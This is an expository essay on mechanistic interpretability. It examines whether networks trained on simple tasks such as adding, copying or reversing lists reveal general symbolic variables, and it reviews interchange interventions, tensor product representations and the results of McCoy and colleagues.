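# Whether neural networks trained on simple tasks reveal general symbolic structure

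## What is claimed when a network is said to contain a symbolic variable

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers choose the layout of the layers, but a training procedure sets the numbers inside them, called weights, by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right. The trained network may work well even though nobody can explain how. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying what happens between input and output.

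In much of this work, researchers train small networks on simple tasks, such as adding three numbers or reversing a list. They then look inside the network and often report that it contains something like the variables of an ordinary computer program. Researchers disagree about how much follows from that. A network may match one program on one task without containing anything useful for a different task, or for inputs unlike those in its training.

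### Hidden states, algorithms and variables

Here, a task is a set of possible inputs and a rule that determines the correct output for each. At each stage of processing an input, a network has a list of numbers called its hidden state. This list may have three numbers in a toy network. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, it has 768 for each word or piece of a word. A representation is the way a hidden state carries a piece of information, such as whatever differs in those 768 numbers between an input of 7 and an input of 8.

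A symbolic algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that applies explicit rules to named variables. One such algorithm for adding three numbers a, b and c has two steps:

1. S = a + b
2. output = S + c

Here S is a symbolic variable, meaning a slot that can hold different values and that the rest of the procedure uses in the same way whatever it holds. The last step adds c to S whether S is 3 or 9, and whether the 9 came from 4 + 5 or 2 + 7.

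To say that a network contains a symbolic variable S is to say that some part of its hidden state plays the role that S plays in the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that a part of a system represents something: the part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information to do the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. The first condition is by far the easiest to demonstrate.

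### Reading a value out does not show that the network uses it

The usual tool for finding information in a network is a probe, a small second model that learns to predict some quantity from hidden states. If a probe can recover a + b from the hidden states of an adding network, those states contain information about the sum. Probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, produced a rich catalogue of what networks' hidden states contain. They warn that high probe accuracy shows that information is present, not that the model depends on it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a general problem for probing and points to interventions as a way to check whether the model uses the information.

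Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network in which a probe can find a value that isn't used to compute the output. The network takes a, b and c and computes three hidden values: a + b, a + b + c, and c. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the middle value. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden state is (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6. A probe will find a + b in the first position with perfect accuracy, but overwriting that position with any other number would leave the output at 6.

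Something similar happens in trained language models. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, wrote prompts that assign one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with a long stretch of filler after each, and then ask for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler the open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B often picked the wrong word. On exactly those failures, a simple probe on the last layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The right value sat in the hidden state and the output came from somewhere else. (These are only the trials on which the model failed. The same information may well drive the answer when the model gets it right.)

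### Swapping the value

Testing whether a network uses a variable requires changing the variable's value and observing the effect. An interchange intervention does this with two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on both, replaces the part of the base run's hidden state thought to hold the variable with the same part from the source run, and lets the base run finish. The experimenter also makes the same swap in the algorithm and works out by hand what the output should be.

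Geiger and colleagues use the example of (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. In the base run of the algorithm, S is 3 and the output is 6. In the source run, S is 9. Moving S = 9 into the base run while leaving c at 3 gives 12. So if some part of the network plays the role of S, moving that part from the source run to the base run should change the network's output from 6 to 12. In the tiny network with output weights 0, 1 and 0, moving the first hidden value leaves the output at 6, so that value fails the test despite its perfect probe result.

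Another network might compute T = b + c first, and then a + T. It gives the same answer as the S algorithm on every input, so comparing their answers cannot distinguish the two. But after its first step this network holds only a and T, so there is no S to swap. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both leave it with a = 1 and T = 5, although S = a + b is 3 for the first and 4 for the second. No method could therefore recover S from that hidden state.

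In this example, an experimenter who mistook the location of T for that of S and swapped it would still get the answer expected for S, because T is 11 in the source run and 1 + 11 is 12. The answers match because a and c both increase by 3 from base to source. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, swapping S still gives 12, but swapping T gives 13. For bases and sources picked at random from the digits 0 to 9, the two predictions agree on 6.7% of pairs. A single successful swap is therefore weak evidence, so researchers run many swaps and count the successes.

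The count is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA: the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For an algorithm A with a variable V, a network N and a set D of base–source pairs (x, x′), it is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{V\leftarrow x'}(x)=A_{V\leftarrow x'}(x)\,\big]$$

The left term in the brackets is the network's output on x after the part aligned with V is set to its state on x′. The right term is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If every intervention on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

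Right answers do not guarantee a high IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes two true-or-false values, so it has four possible inputs and 16 ordered pairs of base and source. The algorithm under test has two intermediate variables, and swapping each one for every pair gives 32 swaps. The network is correct on all four inputs, but six of the swaps give the wrong output, so its IIA is 81.25%.

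In practice, a variable seldom sits in a single neuron. Suppose a network adds three numbers, where S is the sum of the first two and c is the third. Two neurons hold u = S + 2c and v = S − 2c, and the network computes its output as (3u + v)/4, which equals S + c. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 9 and −3, and on the source input (4, 5, 6) they hold 21 and −3. Replacing only u with its source value gives an output of 15, and replacing only v changes nothing, so neither neuron holds S by itself. But one can convert the pair (u, v) to (S, c), set S to its source value of 9, and convert back to get u = 15 and v = 3. The output is then 12, the correct sum of 9 and 3. This conversion is called an alignment map, an invertible function that gives each variable of the algorithm its own coordinates. The direction along which S varies is a subspace of the space of hidden states.

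The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues discusses a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, sameness or difference. A search for the algorithm's intermediate variables ("the first two match", "the last two match") among groups of neurons found nothing, but rotating the coordinates of the hidden state revealed them. Allowing such transformations also makes it easier for a search to succeed, and mathematicians can prove that a perfect fit may be trivial when there are no limits on the alignment map.

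Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) often falls between 0 and 100%, which is hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then tested each of its 12 layers for the partial sums X + Y, Y + Z and X + Z. The three numbers were still separately present up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. Between those layers, each partial sum passed only some of the swaps. X + Y did best, probably because GPT-2 works from left to right and has no access to Z while it processes Y. An "algorithm" with no intermediate step, in which the network just holds the total, scored perfectly at every layer but explained nothing. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or could be completely misleading.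 They propose that the network follows different routes for different inputs, so several algorithms, each covering part of the inputs, describe it better than any one alone.

### What the word "symbolic" adds

A variable that passes these tests is only a variable in one algorithm for one task. Calling it "symbolic" is a stronger claim, which comes from an older argument about the human mind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued against the idea that the mind is a network of simple units without structured symbols. Their main evidence was what they called systematicity, meaning that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but is baffled by "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might be, since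 one can learn any entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part contributes about the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

They also describe what the alternative would look like from the inside. Imagine a system with one feature for John-as-the-one-who-loves and a separate feature for John-as-the-one-loved. The labels share a name, but the features themselves have no more to do with each other than either has with "has a handle". Such a system could represent one of the two sentences and be unable to represent the other. It would have a "punctate" mind, a heap of unrelated abilities. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that one could build a symbolic system out of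 network parts. Their complaint was that nothing about networks as such requires it, and that leaves it as an empirical question about each particular network. It also shows how a swap test could mislead. A feature for John-as-the-one-who-loves might pass every swap among sentences in which John does the loving, and still not be a slot that anyone else could fill. (The next section takes up encodings that do keep the role apart from its filler.)

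Gary Marcus (2001), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, put the demand in terms of rules. A rule over a variable is indifferent to whether a particular value is familiar. English speakers can add "-ing" to a verb they have never heard before. A look-up table that pairs 1 with Adam and 2 with Eve contains no rule in this sense, however accurate it is. Marcus lists five things a system needs:

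- a way to tell variables from their values;
- a way to represent relations between variables, such as y = x + 2;
- a way to bind a value to a variable;
- a way to apply an operation to any value whatever;
- a way to extract such relations from examples.

In Marcus's best-known demonstration, the training examples ask for a copy of the input, so 1010 gives 1010, and likewise for 0100, 1110 and 0000. People who see these examples and are then given 1111 answer 1111. Marcus trained a network only on strings ending in 0, and for 1111 it generally returned 1110. That is a reasonable inference from data in which the last digit is never 1, but it is not the rule people infer. The network fails because of how it is trained. Back-propagation, the standard procedure, changes the weight on a connection from an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity, so the weights from a unit that is always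 0 never change. Each output unit also learns without regard to the targets of the others. In a further simulation, Marcus trained a network to invert all 16 strings (1110 becomes 0001) and to copy only those ending in 0. The network still failed to copy 1111, even though the last digit had taken both values in training.

These were small networks trained from scratch, and the finding does not cover every design. Marcus shows that a network with a single unit for each variable extends the copying rule freely. But the case is directly relevant to IIA, because on strings ending in 0, "copy the input" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" always give the same output, even after any swap between two such strings. An IIA of 100% on those strings could not show which rule the network follows.

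### Why behaviour no longer settles the matter

For a long time, one could argue from behaviour that people generalise like symbol systems and networks do not. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) say this argument is no longer convincing. Large language models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training, such as a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. Even with GPT-2, about 67% of generated sentences had a syntactic structure found in no training sentence. Scale explains part of the change. Meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related learning problems and so gets practice at generalising from a few examples to new cases, explains another part. Newer architectures alone do not explain it, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still fail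 to generalise systematically.

This does not show that networks contain symbols. Networks learn from language, computer code and mathematics, which are products of symbolic systems, so a symbolic description may be correct about the problem a network solves while a different description is correct about how it solves it. Griffiths and colleagues think today's networks probably fall somewhere between plainly implementing symbols and having none, and they call for more diagnostic tasks and more work on internal mechanisms. They note that the internal evidence so far is mixed. Researchers have traced the circuit that lets a language model continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That circuit stops working when the syntax changes slightly, but researchers have found circuits that recur in other tasks and languages.

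### From a weak claim to a strong one

The claim that "the network contains a variable for a + b" can thus mean several things, some much stronger than others. The table lists these meanings for the adding network, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it says of S = a + b | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The network solves the task | Nothing; the sums come out right | Correct outputs on test inputs |
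| The information can be read out | Something in the hidden state varies with a + b | An accurate probe |
| A subspace acts as variable V of algorithm A on this task's inputs | Moving S = 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 12, and so on for other pairs | High IIA on many pairs from the task |
| V works for unseen values and combinations | The swap still works for numbers and pairings kept out of training and out of the search for the subspace | High IIA on those held-out inputs |
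| The same V serves other tasks | The same subspace supplies a + b when the question changes | Successful swaps in the other tasks, with the subspace fixed beforehand |

Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the previous one. The network that starts by computing b + c gets every sum right but has no S. The network with output weights 0, 1 and 0 has a readable S but doesn't use it.

A proposed variable should also be tested on unseen inputs, because a search for a subspace can overfit the inputs it uses. Geiger and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that a variable exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. Their example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child has the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the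 child fails, whatever the child has in mind represents, at best, sameness within some limited domain.

It is a still stronger claim that the variable can serve another task, such as answering "Is a + b greater than c?" For (1, 2, 3) the answer is no, since 3 is not greater than 3. Replacing S = 3 with S = 9 from (4, 5, 6) should change the answer to yes. A network that has learned only to add cannot answer this question, so no experiment on that network in its original form could establish the claim.

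### Breadth of training and breadth of testing

In this debate, "variety" can mean breadth of training or breadth of testing. Breadth of training is how many and how varied the tasks and data are that a network was trained on. Breadth of testing is how many and how varied the tasks and inputs are that are used to check a claim about it. One can be broad while the other is narrow. The GPT-2 small that Pîslar and colleagues studied had been trained on general web text before it learned to add, but they tested its arithmetic on 1,000 sums in a single format. Marcus's copying network was trained very narrowly, and a test outside that training revealed its failure.

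Training a network on more varied tasks may change what it contains. This did not help when Marcus added inversion to copying, but it did help in the meta-learning studies, so the kind of variety evidently matters as well as the amount. However varied the training, only varied tests can show that a variable is general. If researchers find a variable in a model trained on trillions of words but check it on one sentence template, they have evidence only about that template.

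## The view that simple tasks reveal a general symbolic format

A network that reverses lists has no use for a variable that stores a + b, but it might attach values to slots in the same way as a network that adds. If many kinds of networks shared this method, simple tasks would be good places to study it, because the researcher knows exactly what the slots and values are.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They examined small networks that rearrange lists of letters, then large language models working on arithmetic, logic, computer code and English sentences. In nearly every case, they could replace the network's hidden states with values from one kind of equation and change its output little. Their claim is about a format, the way a network combines an item with its position, so it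 is broader than reports of symbol-like variables in a single domain, such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, which covers networks trained on number tasks.

### Writing roles and fillers as numbers

The simplest way to turn a sentence into numbers is to give each word a vector (a list of numbers) and add the vectors. But the sum is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". A system has to record which item occupies which position as well as which items are present, and cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

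One remedy is to use a separate vector for every combination, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this arrangement punctate, and in it the two features have nothing in common except the name. In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed an alternative, the tensor product representation. It gives each filler (the item) one vector and each role (the position) another, and binds the two with a kind of multiplication.

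Take the letters A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1), and the roles 1st = (1, 1) and 2nd = (1, −1). The tensor product of a filler and a role, written ⊗, is a table of every number in the filler times every number in the role. For the list A, B, the sum of the two tables is

$$A\otimes \text{1st}+B\otimes \text{2nd}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

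and for the list B, A it is

$$B\otimes \text{1st}+A\otimes \text{2nd}=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the letters without their roles would have given (4, 3) both times. The tables differ, and a fixed recipe recovers the letter in either position. The recipe for the second letter multiplies the left column by ½ and the right column by −½, then adds across each row. The first table gives (2 + 1, 1.5 − 0.5) = (3, 1), which is B. The second gives (2 − 1, 1.5 + 0.5) = (1, 2), which is A. The same recipe works whatever letters are in the list, as a symbolic variable requires. It works if and only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role's vector is a sum of multiples of the others.

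A trained network's hidden states have their own size and coordinates, so the version that McCoy and colleagues use has two further ingredients:

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

E is the hidden state, and f and r are the vectors for each filler and its role. The matrix W stretches and rotates the table into a vector of the same length as E, and b shifts the result. W and b are the same for every input. Because of W, no single number in E has to correspond to a letter or a position, just as neither neuron in the earlier adding network held S by itself.

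The equation is restrictive. If roles are positions counted from the left, then changing the first letter from Q to V must move the hidden state by the same amount whatever the other letters are. For instance, E(QMZ) − E(QS) + E(VS) must equal E(VMZ). A network could assign hidden states to lists in many ways that break this rule.

### Replacing the encoder with an equation

McCoy and colleagues use a procedure called DISCOVER to test whether ordinary networks learn to follow Smolensky's formula, even though nobody builds them to do so. Their running example is a network that reverses lists, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder turns the list into one hidden state, E, and its decoder turns E into the output.

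1. Train the network until it reverses new lists correctly, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule for assigning a role to each letter.
3. Record E for many lists, and adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's results are as close as possible to the recorded states.
4. For lists kept out of the fitting, compute the hidden state from the equation instead of the encoder, and pass it to the frozen decoder.
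5. Count how often the decoder's entire output is correct. This share is the approximation accuracy.

This equation has to supply everything the decoder needs, whereas a probe recovers only one fact from a hidden state. The decoder was not trained on the equation's results, so it cannot have adapted to them. DISCOVER also computes the new state from scratch, while an interchange intervention takes it from another run of the network.

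In the second step, a person has to guess the role scheme. McCoy and colleagues tried five schemes on lists of up to six letters. The table shows the roles each scheme gives to the letters of Q M Z C and the total number of different roles it needs.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
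| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
| Neighbours ("Wickelroles") | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

A bidirectional role counts the letters on each side, so (0, 3) means that no letters come before and three come after. The bag of words is the null hypothesis because it records which letters are in the list but not their positions.

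Bidirectional roles scored at least 99.98% on all ten copies of the reversing network, each of which started from different random weights. Right-to-left roles scored nearly as well and left-to-right roles scored badly, which makes sense because the task's output begins with the last letter of the input.

### Copying, reversing and interleaving

A result from one network on one task might be a fluke, so McCoy and colleagues added two more tasks and three more kinds of network. The three tasks were copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving it by taking letters alternately from the two ends (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). Lists had one to six letters, and each task had 50,000 training examples. They trained ten copies of each combination of network and task, then fitted one equation to each copy for each of five role schemes, for a total of 600 equations.

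The reversing network above is a GRU, a recurrent network that takes in one letter at a time and updates a single hidden state. A multi-layer perceptron takes in the whole list at once. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, keeps a separate hidden state for each letter. Each state may only need to carry its own letter, so a good fit there is weak evidence of how transformers pack several things together. The team therefore built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can access only the state at the first position, so that state has to hold the whole list.

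With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was above 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations and 0.973 for the other, the reversing bottleneck transformer. The bag of words failed on all twelve. Left-to-right roles fit most copying networks better than right-to-left roles did, while right-to-left roles were the better fit for most reversing networks. For most interleaving networks, neither direction was enough alone.

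Researchers can also use the equation to edit a hidden state piece by piece. If a network is about to reverse W X C, they can subtract the vector for "C in third place" and add the vector for "D in third place". The decoder should then produce D X W. These edits worked almost every time in the three kinds of network that use a single hidden state. They are stronger evidence than replacing the whole state because they show that the separate parts have separate effects.

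*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced DISCOVER and reported less uniform results. The team trained recurrent networks on lists of digits and tested six role schemes, including positions in a tree. Networks with a tree-based design fitted the tree roles and none of the others. A network that read and wrote in both directions fitted none of the schemes, and it had also learned its task less well, with 83% accuracy. It may have used roles that nobody tried, some other format, or no consistent format. Because the equation can fail to fit a network, a good fit is some evidence that the network uses the format it describes.

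### What happens when order does not matter

Unlike copying, reversing and interleaving, sorting gives the same output whatever the order of the input, so Q M Z and Z Q M both become M Q Z. Both teams used sorting as a control. The next table gives the 2018 results for digit lists, as the share for which the frozen decoder still gave the right output.

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Bag of words |
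|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reversing | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The bag of words is useless for the first three tasks but almost as good as any other scheme for sorting. In the 2026 study, it also fitted all four kinds of network trained to sort letters at least reasonably well. Bidirectional roles still fitted somewhat better in most cases, so the networks had not discarded order completely. The fits were looser than before, with the best scheme reaching only 0.871 for the transformer and 0.935 for the GRU. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may follow the format only roughly, or may use a mixture of roles that none of the schemes captures.

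In the worked example, discarding order means giving both positions the same role vector. The tables for A, B and B, A then become identical, so no recipe can recover the second letter. The hidden states would still satisfy the equation perfectly, but they would contain no variable for "second letter". A researcher who studied only sorting might conclude that networks store lists as unordered collections, and one who studied only reversing might conclude that networks number items from the end. Each would be generalizing wrongly from an accurate description of one network.

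The control also shows that we learn little from the format alone, because an unordered collection is a special case of the equation in which every item has the same role. The sorting and reversing networks differ in their sets of roles, which came from the tasks.

The same explanation may apply to networks trained on real sentences. In the 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues fitted their equation to four then-current models that encode an English sentence as a single vector. A bag of words came close to matching most of them. For InferSent, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the error was 0.19 with a bag of words and 0.16 to 0.18 with the structured schemes, on a scale where fitting random vectors gives 1. The clearest exception was a tree-based model of film-review sentiment, with an error of 0.17 using tree positions and 0.27 using a bag of words. Carefully matched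 sentences revealed some sensitivity to word order in all four models, but the team concluded that recurrent networks learn structured representations only when the task requires them. Judging whether one sentence follows from another apparently requires little structure, because a model that ignored word order had done very well at it.

### From letter lists to language models

Predicting the next word of ordinary text depends heavily on word order, so large language models should have more use for roles. McCoy and colleagues tested seven models with public weights, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. These models have no single hidden state for a sentence, so they used the state at the full stop, where information about the preceding words might collect. They trained a new decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from that state, then gave the decoder states computed from the equation.

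The reconstructions were perfect for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with the roles subject, verb and object. Bidirectional roles did about as well as the real states for lists of three to five nouns. They were clearly better than roles based on grammatical position for longer sentences with varied grammar. That surprised the team, so they trained further decoders to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence, but bidirectional roles still did better.

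These results concern what a newly trained decoder can extract, which need not be what the language model uses. The team's second experiment deals with this problem. It uses GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 * 3;
- syllogisms, where the model picks the first valid conclusion from a list of four;
- predicting the output of a short Python program;
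- turning an active sentence into a passive one;
- changing a sentence from the past tense to the present;
- turning a statement into a yes/no question.

Here the equation's outputs replaced the hidden states at all 25 layers, for every token (a word, number or symbol) that the problem could affect. GPT-OSS then produced its answer from the replacements. On each of the six tasks, the best role scheme was one the team had designed for that task. These schemes treat the state at each token as holding that token and all earlier ones, each with a role such as "adjective describing the object". The largest drop from GPT-OSS's own accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

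The team also edited individual parts of these states in 31 different ways, with an average success rate of 90.3%. In −2 + 3 * −4, for example, replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits kept an item but changed its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", moving "polite" from the object to the subject made GPT-OSS continue the text as if the economists were polite. Editing only the states at an item's own token worked nearly as well for replacing the item, but not for moving it to a new role, so information about structure seems to be spread over many tokens.

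A sceptic could say that such an edit just moves a word from fifth place to eighth and has nothing to do with grammar. To check, the team compared two sentences:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Moving "popular" to the last noun takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, the edit designed for one sentence would work on the other. For this kind of sentence in the tense task, matching edits always worked and mismatched ones never did. The difference was smaller with relative clauses, where mismatched edits worked up to 61% of the time. Grammatical roles evidently matter, though word order seems to matter too in some sentences.

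Other studies support the idea of a common format. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the board representation in a network trained on the board game Othello breaks down into vectors for squares, vectors for colours and a matrix that binds them. They could reconstruct from these parts the separate probes that researchers use to read each square. Yang et al., in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe processing steps that convert tokens into abstract variables and back.

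Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used a fitted equation to build probes for the subject, verb and object of a sentence without training any of the probes. The probes for different positions use the same set of filler vectors, yet they largely matched the accuracy of probes trained separately for each position. This would be expected if the representations of "chef" as subject and "chef" as object share a component.

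Their study also shows that an equation can score well on behaviour while leaving some of the variation in the hidden states unexplained. For small networks that copy or reverse lists, the equation accounted for about 94% of this variation and kept the output correct 99.97% of the time. For the final full stop in three language models, they report only that it accounted for more than 60%. The remaining variation may be noise or information that a different task would use. Approximation accuracy cannot distinguish the two, because it measures only what matters for the task being tested.

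### Combinations left out of the fitting

The results for letter lists so far do not rule out the punctate arrangement. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the equation can imitate a look-up table that stores an unrelated vector for every filler-role pair, such as A-in-first-place and A-in-second-place. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building a network whose encoder was such a table, filled with random numbers. DISCOVER fitted the encoder well, although it contained no systematic binding.

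The solution was to leave some letter-position pairs out of the fitting. For the letter lists, the equation's training examples never had A in first place, B in second place and so on up to F in sixth, whether places were counted from the left or the right. The fit could still use A in other positions and other letters in first place. These examples are enough to predict the vector for A in first place if the network combines letters and positions systematically, but they don't help if it uses a look-up table. As expected, with the pairs left out, DISCOVER failed completely on the random table and succeeded on a network built from the formula.

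The team compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose a test list contains n of the missing pairs. A look-up table might still allow the equation to place all the familiar letters correctly and to identify the n letters left over, though not their positions. Guessing would then put all n in the right places with probability

$$\frac{1}{n!}=\frac{1}{n\times(n-1)\times\cdots\times 1}$$

Only lists with several missing pairs can provide evidence of binding. With one missing pair, the baseline is 100% because only one letter is left for the gap. The baseline is 50% with two missing pairs, about 17% with three and about 4% with four.

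On those lists, eleven of the twelve combinations of network and letter task did much better than the baseline on average. The exception was the ordinary transformer trained to interleave. Some of the eleven had near-perfect scores, and others varied widely between runs. The full-stop states of all seven language models also passed, except at the first layer in some cases. GPT-OSS passed on five of its six tasks and failed on arithmetic.

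The arithmetic failure matters because this kind of research often studies sums. The team set aside some of the missing pairs for tuning the method. When each expression contained two of those pairs, arithmetic scored 43%, below the 50% baseline, while the other five tasks scored between 94% and 100%. Perhaps GPT-OSS does not bind numbers to positions in a uniform way. Or the fit may have had too little data, as only nine digits besides 0 were available and three of them were missing from each position. The edits that changed −14 to −34 do not settle this, because they used combinations that the equation had already been fitted to.

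Two features of the test limit what its results show. First, the team used a single rigid template for most of the language-model tests, to make sure that a missing pair was missing under every plausible role scheme. All the passive sentences, for example, had the same two prepositions and two relative clauses in the same places. The results therefore establish systematic binding across words but hardly across sentence structures. Second, the fitting needed a penalty on unnecessary dimensions in the filler and role vectors. In the three models the team checked, accuracy on the tuning examples for full-stop states was zero without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. The penalty is reasonable, since it discourages the look-up-table solution and the team chose its strength on separate pairs. But because the fitting depends on it, a failure may come from the fitting method rather than the network.

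Moreover, these pairs were withheld only from the equation, and the networks had been trained on them. This matters because networks often perform poorly on new combinations. In one study that McCoy and colleagues cite, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop systematic representations only for the combinations in its training data. Their finding would then hold for Marcus's copying network on strings ending in 0, but would give no reason to expect the network to copy 1111.

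### A common format with different variables

McCoy and colleagues state that they are testing only whether some tensor product representation fits a network, not which one. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they will fit even a network that counts only from the left. The equation also includes several rival proposals for binding items to positions as special cases. To find out which roles a network really uses, one would have to keep simplifying the equation until its accuracy dropped, which the team left for later.

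They also chose to supply the roles by hand, because it is easier to study how a network arranges information when you already know what information is there. Hand-made roles can work poorly when you don't, as Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) found in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. They trained a GRU on SCAN, an artificial language of commands in which "jump opposite left" means turn left twice and jump. None of six hand-made role schemes scored above 44%. When a second network learned the roles for itself, the score rose to 94.83%.

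The learned roles were closely adapted to SCAN. One appeared only with the word "and". Another appeared only in commands containing "after", which require the second action to come first. Others marked the last word before "after" or the last word of the phrase following it, where "twice" or "thrice" would be. These roles suit a program that carries out SCAN commands, but it is hard to see how they would be useful for another task.

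The same goes for GPT-OSS, where task-specific roles fitted best every time. One of the arithmetic roles is roughly "second number, negative, in an expression that has contained only a plus sign so far". One of the coding roles is "third token in the definition of the function `alter`, when that function comes second". If those are the variables, they are specific to each task, though the format may well be general.

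One possible objection is that the winning scheme did better because it had more roles, and so more numbers to adjust. On five of the six tasks it had more roles than its main rival, the bidirectional scheme, with 185 against 94 in arithmetic and 3,771 against 1,329 in coding. McCoy and colleagues reply that the number of roles alone does not explain their results. For copying, reversing and interleaving letters, 21 bidirectional roles always beat 729 neighbour roles, although neighbour roles fitted best for two of the four kinds of network trained to sort. In the syllogism task, the task-specific scheme won with fewer roles than its rival. In coding, a simpler task-specific scheme with only 99 roles slightly outperformed the 1,329 bidirectional ones. For the passive and tense tasks, the "popular tutor" edits provide independent evidence. This answers the objection fairly well for four tasks,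 but less convincingly for arithmetic and question formation, which have no comparable check.

The successful approximations of GPT-OSS do not show that it shares variables across tasks, because each task had its own equation at each layer, with separately fitted filler vectors, role vectors, W and b. Three of the tasks have roles with the same names, such as "subject noun", but the results are equally compatible with GPT-OSS using one subject slot for both passives and questions or a different slot for each. At the full stop, roles based on linear position fitted better than roles based on grammar, which further suggests that a single model can arrange the same kind of sentence in more than one way.

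The experiments support a general format much better than a general set of roles. The same form of equation fits networks with different designs, sizes and training, and small networks were a good place to discover it. The roles that go into the equation vary with the task, most plainly in the sorting networks. A researcher who knows the format knows how to search for variables in a new network, but not which ones will be there.

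According to McCoy and colleagues, even the format is only approximate. They favour what Smolensky called limitivism, the view that networks come close to symbol systems without quite becoming them. This lies between two views they reject, that symbols are unnecessary for explaining these networks and that the networks simply implement a symbol system. The edits' average success rate of 0.903 is consistent with limitivism, since exact symbols would give 1.

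In the full-stop experiment, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences from the real hidden states at GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from the equation's versions, although it had trained only on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the real states are noisy copies of an exact structure and that the equation removes the noise. The result suggests that the decoder had learned to rely on that structure. But the equation, unlike the language model, starts from the correct words and positions and puts all of them into the final state, so some of the improvement could come from restoring information that GPT-OSS had lost or never kept at the full stop.

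## The view that symbolic descriptions are approximations tied to a narrow task

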